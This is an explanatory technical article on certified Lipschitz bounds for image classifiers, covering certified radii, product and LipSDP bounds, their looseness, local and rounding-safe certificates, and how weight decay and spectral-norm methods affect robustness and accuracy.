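# Certified Lipschitz bounds, clean accuracy and noise robustness in neural classifiers: how training methods compare

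## What do a Lipschitz bound, clean accuracy and noise accuracy measure?

A Lipschitz bound is a number that limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. For a neural network that classifies images, engineers can combine the bound with the network's scores for a given image to prove that no alteration of the image below a certain size can change the predicted class. They want such proofs because of adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice, but which the network misclassifies. Ordinary testing cannot rule these out, since it covers only the alterations that the testers thought of trying.

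Several training methods keep the Lipschitz bound small. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how it affects the network's accuracy on clean and noisy images.

A classifier takes an input x, here a list of n pixel values, and computes one score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the largest logit. Many networks then apply a softmax, a formula that turns logits into probabilities. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the definitions below use only the logits.

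Most of the evidence comes from three public collections of images. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, each a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). CIFAR-10, which is harder, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Its images are in colour and measure 32 × 32 pixels, so n is 3,072. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition that made ImageNet a standard benchmark. The 2010 competition set had roughly 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes, according to *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). Many of those images show several objects, so even a person would have trouble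 getting close to 100% accuracy.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier gets right. With 10,000 test images, an estimated accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so a gap of a few tenths of a point between two methods is weak evidence on its own that one is more accurate.

### The Lipschitz constant and a bound on it

Write f(x) for the list of logits, and measure distances in the ordinary Euclidean way, as the square root of the summed squared differences. A number L is a Lipschitz bound for f if

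‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y. The smallest L for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, keep the two apart in their notation, and it pays to do the same. A network whose constant is 3 has 3 as a bound, but also 5, and also 500. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, as Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, point out. No known method stays feasible for every network as networks grow, so in practice people work with bounds and hope that these are not too far off.

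A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector, the bias. The bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the layer's Lipschitz constant depends only on W. It equals the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector, which is W's largest singular value, or spectral norm. If W triples the first coordinate and halves the second, its spectral norm is 3. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives the simplest bound for a whole network, but this bound is often very loose.

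The definition covers every pair of inputs, including arrays of static that no camera would record, so even the exact constant can overstate how quickly the logits change near a real photograph. The definition applies to the logits and not to the predicted label, because a label jumps from "cat" to "dog" at a decision boundary, and a function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that "Lipschitz classifier" is shorthand for a classifier with Lipschitz logits.

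### The certified radius

The logit margin m is the score of the top class minus the score of the runner-up. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) distinguishes it from the input margin, which is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. Users want to know the input margin, but it is hard to compute, while the logit margin can be calculated directly from the scores behind each prediction. A Lipschitz bound converts the logit margin into a lower limit on the input margin. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proved the formula for this conversion in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), and the field still uses it.

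Take an image with predicted class c and margin m, and add a perturbation of length r. By the definition of L, the list of logits moves a distance of at most L·r. Now pick any other class j. Class c can lose ground to j in two ways: its own logit can fall, by some amount a, and the logit of j can rise, by some amount b. Both changes are parts of the same movement, so

a² + b² ≤ (L·r)².

Under that limit the sum a + b is largest when the two amounts are equal. Each is then L·r/√2, and together they come to √2·L·r. The lead of c over j was at least m to begin with, so after the perturbation it is still at least

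m − √2·L·r.

This stays positive as long as r is smaller than

R = m / (√2·L).

The argument works for every class j, so nothing can overtake c within that distance. R is the certified radius.

The factor is √2 because L·r bounds the Euclidean length of the change in all the logits together, so two logits cannot both move by the full L·r. If they could, the factor would be 2. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) also derives √2, by writing the lead of c over j as the dot product of the logits with a vector that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The length of that vector is √2. The paper's theorem also covers other norms. If the size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the change in the logits is measured the same way, the factor is 2, so radii in different norms are not comparable without a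 conversion.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also gave a variant for networks that end in a linear layer. It replaces √2·L with the product of a Lipschitz bound for the earlier layers and the distance between the final layer's weight vectors for the two competing classes. If L is the product of that same bound and a bound for the final layer, the variant's radius is at least as large as the plain formula's. They use the variant in their experiments.

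Robustness can also be certified by formal verification or randomized smoothing. Formal verification encodes the whole network as a system of constraints for a solver, and the computation required grows steeply with the network's size. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. Brau and colleagues stress that a Lipschitz certificate is attractive because it requires little computation. Once L is known, one ordinary run of the network gives the logits, and a single division then gives the radius.

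### Why L alone does not rank classifiers

Suppose a network with L = 10 gives an image the logits (4, 1, 0). The margin is 3, so the certified radius is 3 / (√2 · 10) = 0.21. A perturbation of length 0.2 moves the logits by at most 2 and reduces the margin by at most √2 · 2 = 2.83, so the first class stays ahead. A perturbation of length 0.25 could in principle reduce the margin by 3.54, so the prediction is no longer guaranteed to stay the same, although it may well do so.

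If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.21 can change one value by 0.21, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.004 each, which is roughly one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

If we divide the weights and biases of the last layer by 10, the logits become (0.4, 0.1, 0). L falls from 10 to 1 and the margin from 3 to 0.3, so the radius, 0.3 / 1.41, is still 0.21. The order of the logits stays the same for every image, so the network makes the same predictions as before, with or without noise. The tenfold drop in L therefore does not make the network more robust.

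The network's confidence does change, with the softmax probability of the first class dropping from 94% to 41%. Dividing all logits by a constant is called temperature scaling, and it is a standard way to correct overconfident networks. Chiron and colleagues work out that it scales the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor, which leaves every certified radius unchanged. To increase the radii, training has to change the shape of the function.

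A network that outputs "frog" for every image is an even simpler case. Its Lipschitz constant is 0, the lowest possible, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%.

A margin without a Lipschitz bound is just as misleading. Brau and colleagues compare a standard network, a ResNet-56, with a 1-Lipschitz network (one with L = 1) around one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet has a margin of 10.2, but a move of about 0.07 in the wrong direction reduces it to zero. From the radius formula, the ResNet's Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2 / (√2 × 0.07), or a little over 100. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, with a margin of only 0.34. However, the tutorial warns that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to its margins can produce certificates that are correct but close to zero. A list of Lipschitz bounds is therefore hard to interpret without the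 margins or radii.

### Noise, attacks and proofs

The certified radius R covers every perturbation shorter than R, including the worst case, which an attacker with full knowledge of the network would choose. Noise accuracy measures how well the classifier handles typical perturbations. It is the share of images the classifier still gets right after independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ is added to each pixel value. How strong the noise is depends on σ relative to the range of pixel values. Pauli and colleagues used MNIST images with pixel values from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.1 in their tests is a tenth of the range from black to white.

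Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, describe both noise robustness and worst-case robustness in terms of a classifier's error set, which is all the inputs it gets wrong. Noise accuracy is the probability that a noisy image lands outside this set. Worst-case robustness depends on the distance from the clean image to the nearest point of the set, however thin the set is there. Random noise rarely points directly toward that nearest point. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, estimate that when the decision boundary is nearly flat, a perturbation in a random direction must be about √n times as long as the worst-case one to cross it, where n is the input dimension.

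A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. If a network confidently classifies a truck as a ship, the formula gives a large radius within which the label stays "ship". Certified accuracy therefore counts a test image only if the classifier labels it correctly and the certified radius is at least a stated size ε. At ε = 0 certified accuracy equals clean accuracy (ties between logits aside), and it cannot rise as ε grows. A method that reduces clean accuracy therefore also reduces the highest certified accuracy it can reach at any radius.

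The quantity one would really like is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier gets right and continues to get right under every perturbation up to ε. Computing it exactly is again NP-hard. Chiron and colleagues set out how two measurable quantities enclose it:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Accuracy under attack is the share of images that the classifier still gets right after a program searches for a perturbation of size ε or less that would make it wrong. The search can miss such a perturbation, so the measured accuracy can be too high. Certified accuracy can be too low, because L may be far above the true Lipschitz constant or because the network may be much steeper elsewhere than near the image.

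Suppose a classifier labels 75 of 100 test images correctly. Of these, 50 have a certified radius of at least 0.2, and an attack of size 0.2 flips 10 of the others. Then between 50 and 65 of the images are robust at that size. The uncertainty comes from the 15 correctly labeled images that are neither certified nor flipped. A tighter bound might prove some of them robust, and a stronger attack might flip others.

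The gap between certified robustness and robustness measured by an attack can be wide. In 2018 Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with a loss function that pushed the margins up. They could certify a radius above 0.029 for more than half of the test images. Under an attack with perturbations of size 0.2, about seven times that radius, accuracy was still 86.90%. We can't tell from these numbers how much of the difference was real robustness and how much was due to a weak attack. There was reason to suspect weak attacks at the time. The same paper recounts that researchers found many of the defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, inadequate soon after the acceptances became public. A better attack cannot lower a certified accuracy if L really is an upper bound, but some certification software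 has failed to meet that condition.

### Four families of training method

Weight decay, or L2 regularization, shrinks all the weights of a network during training. Spectral-norm methods penalize, rescale or cap the largest singular value of each weight matrix. Semidefinite-constrained training penalizes or caps a Lipschitz bound computed by convex optimization. Pauli and colleagues proposed it in 2020 for networks with several layers. 1-Lipschitz networks consist of layers that cannot amplify a change in their input, whatever parameter values they learn.

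## How is a Lipschitz bound certified, and how tight is it?

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, and a ReLU network shows why. Each hidden unit is either on, and passes its input through, or off, and outputs zero. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear map whose Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of a single matrix. But N hidden units have up to 2^N on-off patterns, and the network's Lipschitz constant is the largest of these norms over the patterns that inputs can actually produce. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training* that exact algorithms exist only for piecewise linear activations such as ReLU, and that their running time grows faster than any polynomial.

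### The product bound

For a ReLU network with weight matrices W0, W1 and so on, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is the product of the matrices' spectral norms. This product bound requires very little computation, because power iteration estimates each norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose.

The product bound assumes that every layer stretches the same perturbation by its maximum factor, but the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. The resulting error compounds with depth. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) compared the product bound with a semidefinite bound, explained below, on randomly generated ReLU networks with 40 neurons per layer. For a 5-layer network, the product bound was 24.3 and the semidefinite bound was 3.8. For a 25-layer network, they were 24,404 and 2.1, so the product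 bound was at least 11,500 times too large.

### LipSDP

The product bound holds for any activation function with Lipschitz constant 1, as Syed and Hu (2025) observe in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*. ReLU and tanh also never decrease, so the slope between any two points on their curves is at least 0 and at most 1. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) used these slope limits to build a method called LipSDP in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*.

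The slope limits fit into one quadratic inequality:

b · (a − b) ≥ 0.

The product b(a − b) is nonnegative when b lies between 0 and a, because the two factors then have the same sign or one of them is zero, and it is negative otherwise. For general slope limits α and β, the inequality is (b − αa)(βa − b) ≥ 0.

Now take a network with one hidden layer. Let u be the difference between two inputs and v the resulting difference between the hidden activations. The input to hidden unit i changes by (W0u)ᵢ, since the biases cancel, so for every unit

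vᵢ · ((W0u)ᵢ − vᵢ) ≥ 0.

We want to prove that ‖W1v‖² ≤ L²‖u‖². To do so, it is enough to find multipliers tᵢ ≥ 0, one per hidden unit, such that

‖W1v‖² − L²‖u‖² + 2 Σ tᵢ vᵢ((W0u)ᵢ − vᵢ) ≤ 0

for all vectors u and v. Whenever u and v come from the actual network, the sum is zero or positive, so the rest of the left side must be zero or negative, and that is the claim. The left side is a quadratic expression in u and v, so a symmetric matrix describes it:

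```
P = [ −L²·I     W0ᵀT        ]
    [ T·W0      W1ᵀW1 − 2T  ]
```

Here I is the identity matrix and T is the diagonal matrix of multipliers. The inequality holds for all u and v exactly when P has no positive eigenvalue. Finding the smallest L² for which some T achieves this is a semidefinite program, which is convex, so a solver can find its global minimum. A deeper network needs a larger matrix, with one block for the input and one for each hidden layer, but the argument is the same.

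### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units, two outputs and no biases, with

W0 = diag(10, 0.1) and W1 = diag(0.1, 10).

Both matrices have spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100. But the first output is 0.1 · ReLU(10x₁), which equals ReLU(x₁), and the second is 10 · ReLU(0.1x₂), which equals ReLU(x₂). The network applies ReLU to each input, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

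Since both weight matrices are diagonal, P splits into two separate 2 × 2 matrices:

```
[ −L²     10·t₁        ]         [ −L²      0.1·t₂      ]
[ 10·t₁   0.01 − 2·t₁  ]         [ 0.1·t₂   100 − 2·t₂  ]
```

A symmetric 2 × 2 matrix has no positive eigenvalue exactly when neither diagonal entry is positive and the determinant is not negative. For the matrix on the left, the determinant condition is

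L² ≥ 100t₁² / (2t₁ − 0.01).

The right side is smallest at t₁ = 0.01, where it equals 0.01 / 0.01 = 1. For the other matrix the condition is

L² ≥ 0.01t₂² / (2t₂ − 100),

and the minimum, at t₂ = 100, is 100 / 100 = 1. So T = diag(0.01, 100) proves that L = 1 is a Lipschitz bound, and no smaller number could be one.

The two multipliers differ by a factor of 10,000. Fazlyab and colleagues also propose LipSDP-Layer, a variant that takes less computation because it uses a single multiplier for each layer. In this example, the matrix on the right requires the shared multiplier t to be above 50, and the matrix on the left then requires L² to be above 2,500. The smallest bound is L = 50.005, reached at t = 50.005. This is half the product bound but still 50 times the true constant.

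### What LipSDP costs

A solver for semidefinite programs repeatedly factorizes large matrices, and factorizing a dense N × N matrix takes on the order of N³ operations. Fazlyab and colleagues timed LipSDP-Neuron, the version with one multiplier per neuron, on networks with one hidden layer. It took 5 seconds for 500 neurons, 28 seconds for 1,000 and 201 seconds for 2,000. Doubling the neurons from 1,500 to 3,000 multiplied the time by 9, compared with the factor of 8 that cubic growth would give.

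Xu and Sivaranjani's timings also look cubic in depth, though they describe the growth as exponential. With 60 neurons per layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 3.8 seconds for 5 layers and 417 seconds for 25. Five times the depth therefore took 111 times as long, close to the 125 times (5³) expected from cubic growth. Cubic growth is still a serious obstacle for image classifiers, which can have hundreds of thousands of hidden units.

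To keep the computation manageable, one can split a deep network into short pieces, bound each piece with LipSDP, and multiply the bounds. Fazlyab and colleagues bounded a network with 500 hidden layers and 50,000 neurons this way in about 12 minutes. The multiplication at each cut brings back some of the looseness of the product bound.

### The 2020 counterexample

The original paper had a third variant, LipSDP-Network, which was supposed to be the most accurate. It added a multiplier for every pair of neurons. The reasoning was that all neurons use the same activation function, so the slope limits should also apply between two different neurons. In 2020 Pauli and colleagues showed that this reasoning is wrong.

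The paper's check uses two ReLU units. The first unit's input rises from −1.5 to 0 while its output stays at 0. The second unit's input and output both rise from 0 to 1. Subtracting the second unit's changes from the first's gives a = 0.5 for the inputs and b = −1 for the outputs. If the slope limits applied to these differences, a and b would have the same sign. The variant needs 2b(a − b) to be at least zero, but here it is −3. The paper prints −2, which would also refute the claim. The slope limits hold between any two points on the ReLU curve, but how much a unit's output changes depends on where its input starts, and two units can start at different points.

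The error makes the method return false bounds. Pauli and colleagues built a small tanh network that computes

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5,

which looks much like a cosine between −π/2 and π/2. Its slope at x = −1 is about 0.93, so no valid bound can be lower than that. The two hidden units have equal input weights and opposite output weights. If we put all the weight on the multiplier for the pair, the off-diagonal blocks of P become zero, the lower right block has no positive eigenvalue, and the matrix inequality holds for every positive L², however small. LipSDP-Network would "prove" that the function is almost constant.

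The fix is to restrict T to diagonal matrices with non-negative entries, as in the derivation above. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer already met this condition, so they remain valid. Fazlyab and colleagues had reported that the pairwise variant came very close to a simple lower bound in numerical experiments. The counterexample shows that this variant can return values below the true constant, so that closeness is not evidence of accuracy. From here on, LipSDP means the version with one multiplier per neuron.

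### Why bounds come out loose

Kuang and colleagues trace the looseness of the product bound to dead units, biases that cancel and badly scaled layers. LipSDP fixes the scaling problem completely but can fail to fix the other two.

Bad scaling caused the problem in the worked example. Because ReLU(λx) = λ · ReLU(x) for any positive λ, we can multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by λ and divide its outgoing weights by λ without changing what the network computes. Kuang and colleagues prove that such rescaling can make the product bound of any ReLU network arbitrarily large. The rescaling does not affect the LipSDP bound, because dividing the unit's multiplier by λ² exactly compensates for the change. LipSDP-Layer cannot make this adjustment for individual units.

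For biases, consider a network with one input and 100 hidden units:

f(x) = −ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 3) + … + ReLU(x + 100).

As x increases, the units switch on one at a time, and each new one cancels the slope of the one before. The total slope alternates between 1 and 0, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. Both weight matrices have spectral norm √100 = 10, so the product bound is 100. If the weights stay the same but the biases change to 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, only the 50 units with a minus sign are on for x between −1 and 1, and the slope there is −50. The matrix P contains no biases, so LipSDP must give both networks the same bound, which has to be at least 50. Setting every multiplier to 50 gives a bound of exactly 50, which is tight for the second network and 50 times too large for the first. Any other method that ignores the biases must also give a bound at least 50 times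 too large for the first network.

The bounds are even looser for dead units, which output 0 for every input. Let y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, z is always 0, and the Lipschitz constant from x to z is 0. The product bound and the LipSDP bound are both 1,000,000. The slope limits in LipSDP allow y to rise by 1,000 and z to fall by 1,000,000 when x rises by 1, because each change is possible for a ReLU taken on its own. The inequality does not account for z's unit always being off.

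| Example | Product bound | LipSDP | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly scaled layers | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Biases that cancel | 100 | 50 | 1 |
| Dead unit | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

These are extreme cases, each constructed to isolate one cause. How much each cause contributes in a trained network has to be measured, since it can't be determined from the upper bound alone.

### A small bound is not necessarily tight

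Measuring how loose an upper bound is requires a lower bound on the same network's Lipschitz constant. Any two different inputs give a lower bound, which is the distance between their outputs divided by the distance between the inputs. Kuang and colleagues started from pairs of training images and used an optimizer to move both images to maximize this ratio. They repeated the search twenty times and kept the largest ratio. The tightness ratio is the upper bound divided by this lower bound.

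They applied the method to MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 128 units each. These used sine and cosine as activation functions.

| Training | Product bound | Steepest pair found | Tightness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 187.32 | 58.99 | 3.18 |
| With a penalty on the product bound | 5.69 | 5.18 | 1.10 |

The search may miss the steepest pair of inputs, so the certified bound for the ordinary network could be anywhere from 1 to 3.18 times the true Lipschitz constant.

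L is 33 times smaller for the penalized network, but the two rows describe different functions, so this ratio does not measure how much tighter the bound is. The penalized network's upper bound is 5.69 and the ordinary network's lower bound is 58.99, so the Lipschitz constant itself fell by a factor of at least 10. A gain in tightness can account for at most a factor of 3.18. Without the lower bounds, we could not separate the two effects.

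The tightness ratio also depends on how we measure distance. When Kuang and colleagues measured it by the largest change in any one coordinate, the product bound of an ordinary MNIST network with absolute-value activations was 20,649. The steepest pair of inputs they found had a ratio of output change to input change of 248, which gives a tightness ratio of 83. Some of that gap could be due to the search missing steeper pairs.

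A bound can be much lower than the product bound and still not be tight, because the product bound is very loose, but many papers call a bound tight on this basis. Fazlyab and colleagues also compared their results with an intended lower bound, the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices. This is guaranteed to be a lower bound only if some input puts every unit at slope 1 at once. In the dead-unit example it equals a million, while the true constant is 0. Their conclusion that LipSDP almost reached the true constant on MNIST networks may be correct, but confirming it would require pairs of inputs between which the network's output changes almost as fast as the LipSDP bound allows.

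### Faster bounds without a solver

LipSDP searches for the best multipliers, but any multipliers that satisfy the matrix inequality give a valid bound. Syed and Hu show that the product bound corresponds to one such choice. One possible compromise is therefore to choose good multipliers with a formula instead of running the solver.

An earlier method of this kind, ECLipsE-Fast, goes through the network one layer at a time. It starts with M equal to the identity matrix. At each hidden layer with weights W it chooses a diagonal matrix Λ and computes

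2Λ − ΛWM⁻¹WᵀΛ,

which becomes the M for the next layer. The result must have only positive eigenvalues. At the output layer, L² is the largest eigenvalue of WM⁻¹Wᵀ. ECLipsE-Fast gives all units in a layer the same entry in Λ, namely 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of WM⁻¹Wᵀ.

Syed and Hu noticed that this choice does not depend on the next layer's weights, so it is usually not the best. They replaced the 1 with an adjustable number between 0 and 2. They also derived formulas that give each unit its own entry, for example by dividing by the sum of the absolute values in that unit's row of WM⁻¹Wᵀ. Which formula will work best on a given network is hard to predict, but they all need little enough computation that one can try each of them. In their experiments, the new bounds improved on ECLipsE-Fast.

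In the worked example, the product bound is 100 and ECLipsE-Fast gives L = 70.7. Adjusting the numerator lowers this to about 50, close to the best that a shared multiplier can do. The row-sum formula gives exactly 1, but the example favors this formula because the weight matrices are diagonal, with only one nonzero entry in each row. With ordinary weights, the row sums overestimate.

### Local bounds

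All the bounds so far are global, meaning they hold for every pair of inputs. To certify one image, it is enough to know how steep the network is near that image. Xu and Sivaranjani designed ECLipsE-Gen-Local for this purpose. It computes a Lipschitz bound that is valid within a ball of chosen radius around an input.

The method runs the network on the input at the center of the ball and records the value that enters each hidden unit. It then multiplies a bound on how fast that value can change by the ball's radius, which gives an interval that contains every value the unit can receive from inputs in the ball. The method replaces the general slope limits with the smallest and largest slopes of the activation function on this interval. If a ReLU's input stays negative throughout the ball, both limits are 0. If a tanh unit's input stays between 1 and 2, the slope is between 0.07 and 0.42, rather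 than between the general limits of 0 and 1. The method uses these narrower limits to choose the multipliers for that layer, then moves on to the next.

This method addresses the problems that LipSDP leaves, because it uses the biases and can detect dead units. It also replaces one large optimization problem with a series of small ones, and the amount of computation grows only linearly with depth. Of its three versions, Acc has one multiplier per neuron, Fast has one per layer, and CF uses a formula instead of a solver.

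Xu and Sivaranjani tested them on random networks with five inputs, using a ball of radius 1. For the ReLU network with 25 layers of 60 neurons, the results were:

| Method | Bound | Valid for | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 106,596 | all inputs | – |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 7.9 | all inputs | 417 |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, Acc | 0.002 | the ball | 36 |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, CF | 206 | the ball | 0.3 |

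The LipSDP bound of 7.9 and the local bound of 0.002 could both be close to the true values, because the network is nearly flat inside this ball and may be much steeper elsewhere. The gap therefore doesn't show that LipSDP is loose by a factor of 4,000. A local bound can also be higher than a global one. For the network with 15 layers of 60 neurons, Acc gave a local bound of 28.3, while LipSDP-Neuron gave 16.2 for all inputs. Acc fixes each layer's multipliers before it reaches the later layers, which can loosen the bound more than the local information tightens it.

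The spectral norm of the network's derivative at the center of a ball is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant, which makes it a good test of tightness for small balls. In a 30-layer network, this norm was 0.0015, while the product bound was 3.07 × 10¹⁰. As the ball shrank, the bounds from Acc and Fast fell nearly to the derivative's norm. The Acc bound dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25 and the Fast bound at 1/125.

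The experiment most relevant to certification used two MNIST networks, each with three hidden layers of 128 units and at least 98% clean accuracy. One had ordinary training, and the other had an added penalty on the size of the network's derivatives, meant to make it more robust. Xu and Sivaranjani used Fast to compute local bounds at 20 sampled images, for eight ball sizes from 1/2 down to 1/256, and attacked both networks with perturbations of the same sizes. At every size, the robustly trained network had the smaller average bound, and the attack changed fewer of its predictions. This makes it plausible that local bounds track robustness, but two networks are too few to show how well they predict it in general.

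They then computed certified radii for the robustly trained network. A local bound is valid only inside its ball, so if the ball has radius ε, the certified radius is the smaller of ε and m / (√2·L). A larger ball allows a larger radius but tends to have a larger L, so it helps to try several sizes. The mean certified radius was 6.14 times the mean radius from the product bound. This network's product bound was 236.4, so a logit margin of 10 gives a radius of 0.03 with that bound, and 6.14 times that is 0.18.

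Part of this gain probably comes from the slope limits of the activation functions rather than from locality. Fast uses these limits, as LipSDP does, so it would usually beat the product bound even without local information. A comparison with a global LipSDP bound on the same network would have separated the two contributions. Local bounds also have the practical drawback that they must be computed again for every image, rather than once per network like a global bound.

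### Rounding errors

The proofs above assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the output of a network with a small Lipschitz constant on paper can jump on real hardware. For example, suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU(x + 16,777,216) and the output layer then subtracts 16,777,216. In exact arithmetic, the network returns x for all inputs of ordinary size, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the representable numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart. If x is exactly 1, the sum rounds down and the output is 0. For the next representable input, about 1.00000012, the sum rounds up and the output is 2, so the output changes about 17 million times as much as the input.

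Nobody trains networks with such biases, and the errors in practice are far smaller. But a certificate is supposed to hold without exception, and an attacker can search for inputs where rounding makes it wrong.

Rounding and early stopping can also affect L itself. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so if it stops too soon, the "bound" is too small. If each of 20 layers comes out 1% too low, the product is 18% too low and every certified radius is 22% too large. Solvers for semidefinite programs have a similar weakness because they satisfy the matrix inequality only up to a tolerance. Xu and Sivaranjani check the inequality again after each solver run and switch to a closed-form version if it doesn't hold. This catches large failures, but the check itself uses rounded arithmetic.

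A certificate is sound only if its computation rounds in the safe direction at every step. For spectral norms, this means using a method that approaches the norm from above and rounding every operation up. For LipSDP, it is enough to check the final multipliers with interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for each number, and to raise L² slightly if the check fails. The solver does not have to be reliable, because any multipliers that pass the check give a valid bound.

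The errors in the logits need an allowance as well. Suppose we can prove that rounding shifts each logit by at most e, both for the original image and for every perturbed version within the radius. The true margin of the original image is then at least m − 2e, where m is the margin that the computer reports. After the perturbation, the true margin has to stay above 2e, so that rounding cannot reverse the order of the two classes. The certified radius becomes

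R = (m − 4e) / (√2·L).

If m is 4e or less, there is no certificate for that image.

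## How do weight decay and spectral-norm methods change the bound?

Engineers usually add weight decay to reduce overfitting, but it also tends to lower the product bound. The sum of a matrix's squared weights equals the sum of its squared singular values, and the square root of this sum is the Frobenius norm. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is only one term in the sum when squared, so it is never larger than the Frobenius norm.

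Let S₁, S₂ and so on be the sums of squared weights in the D layers, and let S be their total. For activation functions with constant 1, the product bound L then satisfies

L² ≤ S₁ · S₂ · … · S_D ≤ (S/D)^D.

The second step uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, which implies that non-negative numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are all equal. Taking the square root gives L ≤ (S/D)^(D/2). Weight decay lowers S and therefore this ceiling on L. Halving S divides the ceiling by 2.8 in a network with 3 layers and by 32 in one with 10.

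The ceiling is far too high to certify anything. A 128 × 128 rotation matrix leaves all lengths unchanged, so its spectral norm is 1, but its squared weights add up to 128. Three such layers have a product bound of 1 and a ceiling of 1,448. L could rise while S falls if training concentrated the remaining weight in a few directions, so how much weight decay lowers L in practice has to be measured.

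### Weight decay in two experiments

In *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, Abuduweili and Liu (2024) trained MNIST classifiers with four strengths of weight decay and measured their certified accuracy at a radius of 1.

| Penalty strength | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Lipschitz estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 58.3% | 102.6 |
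| 0.0001 | 96.4% | 59.4% | 100.9 |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 67.5% | 87.0 |
| 0.01 | 94.0% | 84.1% | 40.1 |

The strongest penalty lowered the Lipschitz estimate by 61% and raised certified accuracy by 26 percentage points, but it lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points.

Abuduweili and Liu computed the certificates with interval bound propagation, which does not use L. It computes a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer. Smaller weights make these ranges narrower, so weight decay can increase certified accuracy whatever happens to L. Certifying a radius of 1 from L = 40.1 would require a logit margin of 57. Another experiment in the paper also suggests that the extra certificates don't depend on a smaller L. Networks that started training with smaller weights had a Lipschitz estimate of 99.7, almost the same as the 102.5 of the standard ones, but their certified accuracy was 72.0%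 instead of 58.3%.

An older experiment, in Høier and Zach's *Lifted Regression/Reconstruction Networks* (2020), did use the radius formula. They trained an unusual kind of network that finds the values of its hidden units by minimizing an energy function. All its layers except the last have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by design, so the spectral norm of the last weight matrix bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. They applied weight decay only to that matrix and compared two strengths, one 10 times the other. They used MNIST and two datasets in the same format, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters).

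| Data set | L | Median margin | Median certified radius | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 → 0.46 | 0.93 → 0.70 | 0.70 → 1.08 | 97.2% → 95.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.07 → 0.41 | 0.69 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.82 | 85.7% → 82.4% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 0.95 → 0.42 | 0.68 → 0.41 | 0.51 → 0.69 | 85.6% → 80.5% |

The radii grew, so the stronger decay did more than scale the logits down. On MNIST, L fell by half and the median margin by only a quarter. The radii grew least on Kuzushiji-MNIST, where margins and accuracy fell the most. The trade-off may be quite different in ordinary networks, where decay acts on every layer and the product bound can be loose.

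### Decay, penalties, normalization and caps

The product bound depends only on the largest singular value of each matrix, but weight decay shrinks all of them. Other methods act more directly on the largest. The table shows how one application of each method changes a matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 1.

| Method | Result | Can it guarantee a bound chosen in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 10% | 2.7, 0.9, 0.9 | Only with some optimizers |
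| Spectral penalty of 10% | 2.7, 1, 1 | No |
| Spectral normalization | 1, 0.33, 0.33 | Yes |
| Cap at 1 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes, if the cap holds after every step |

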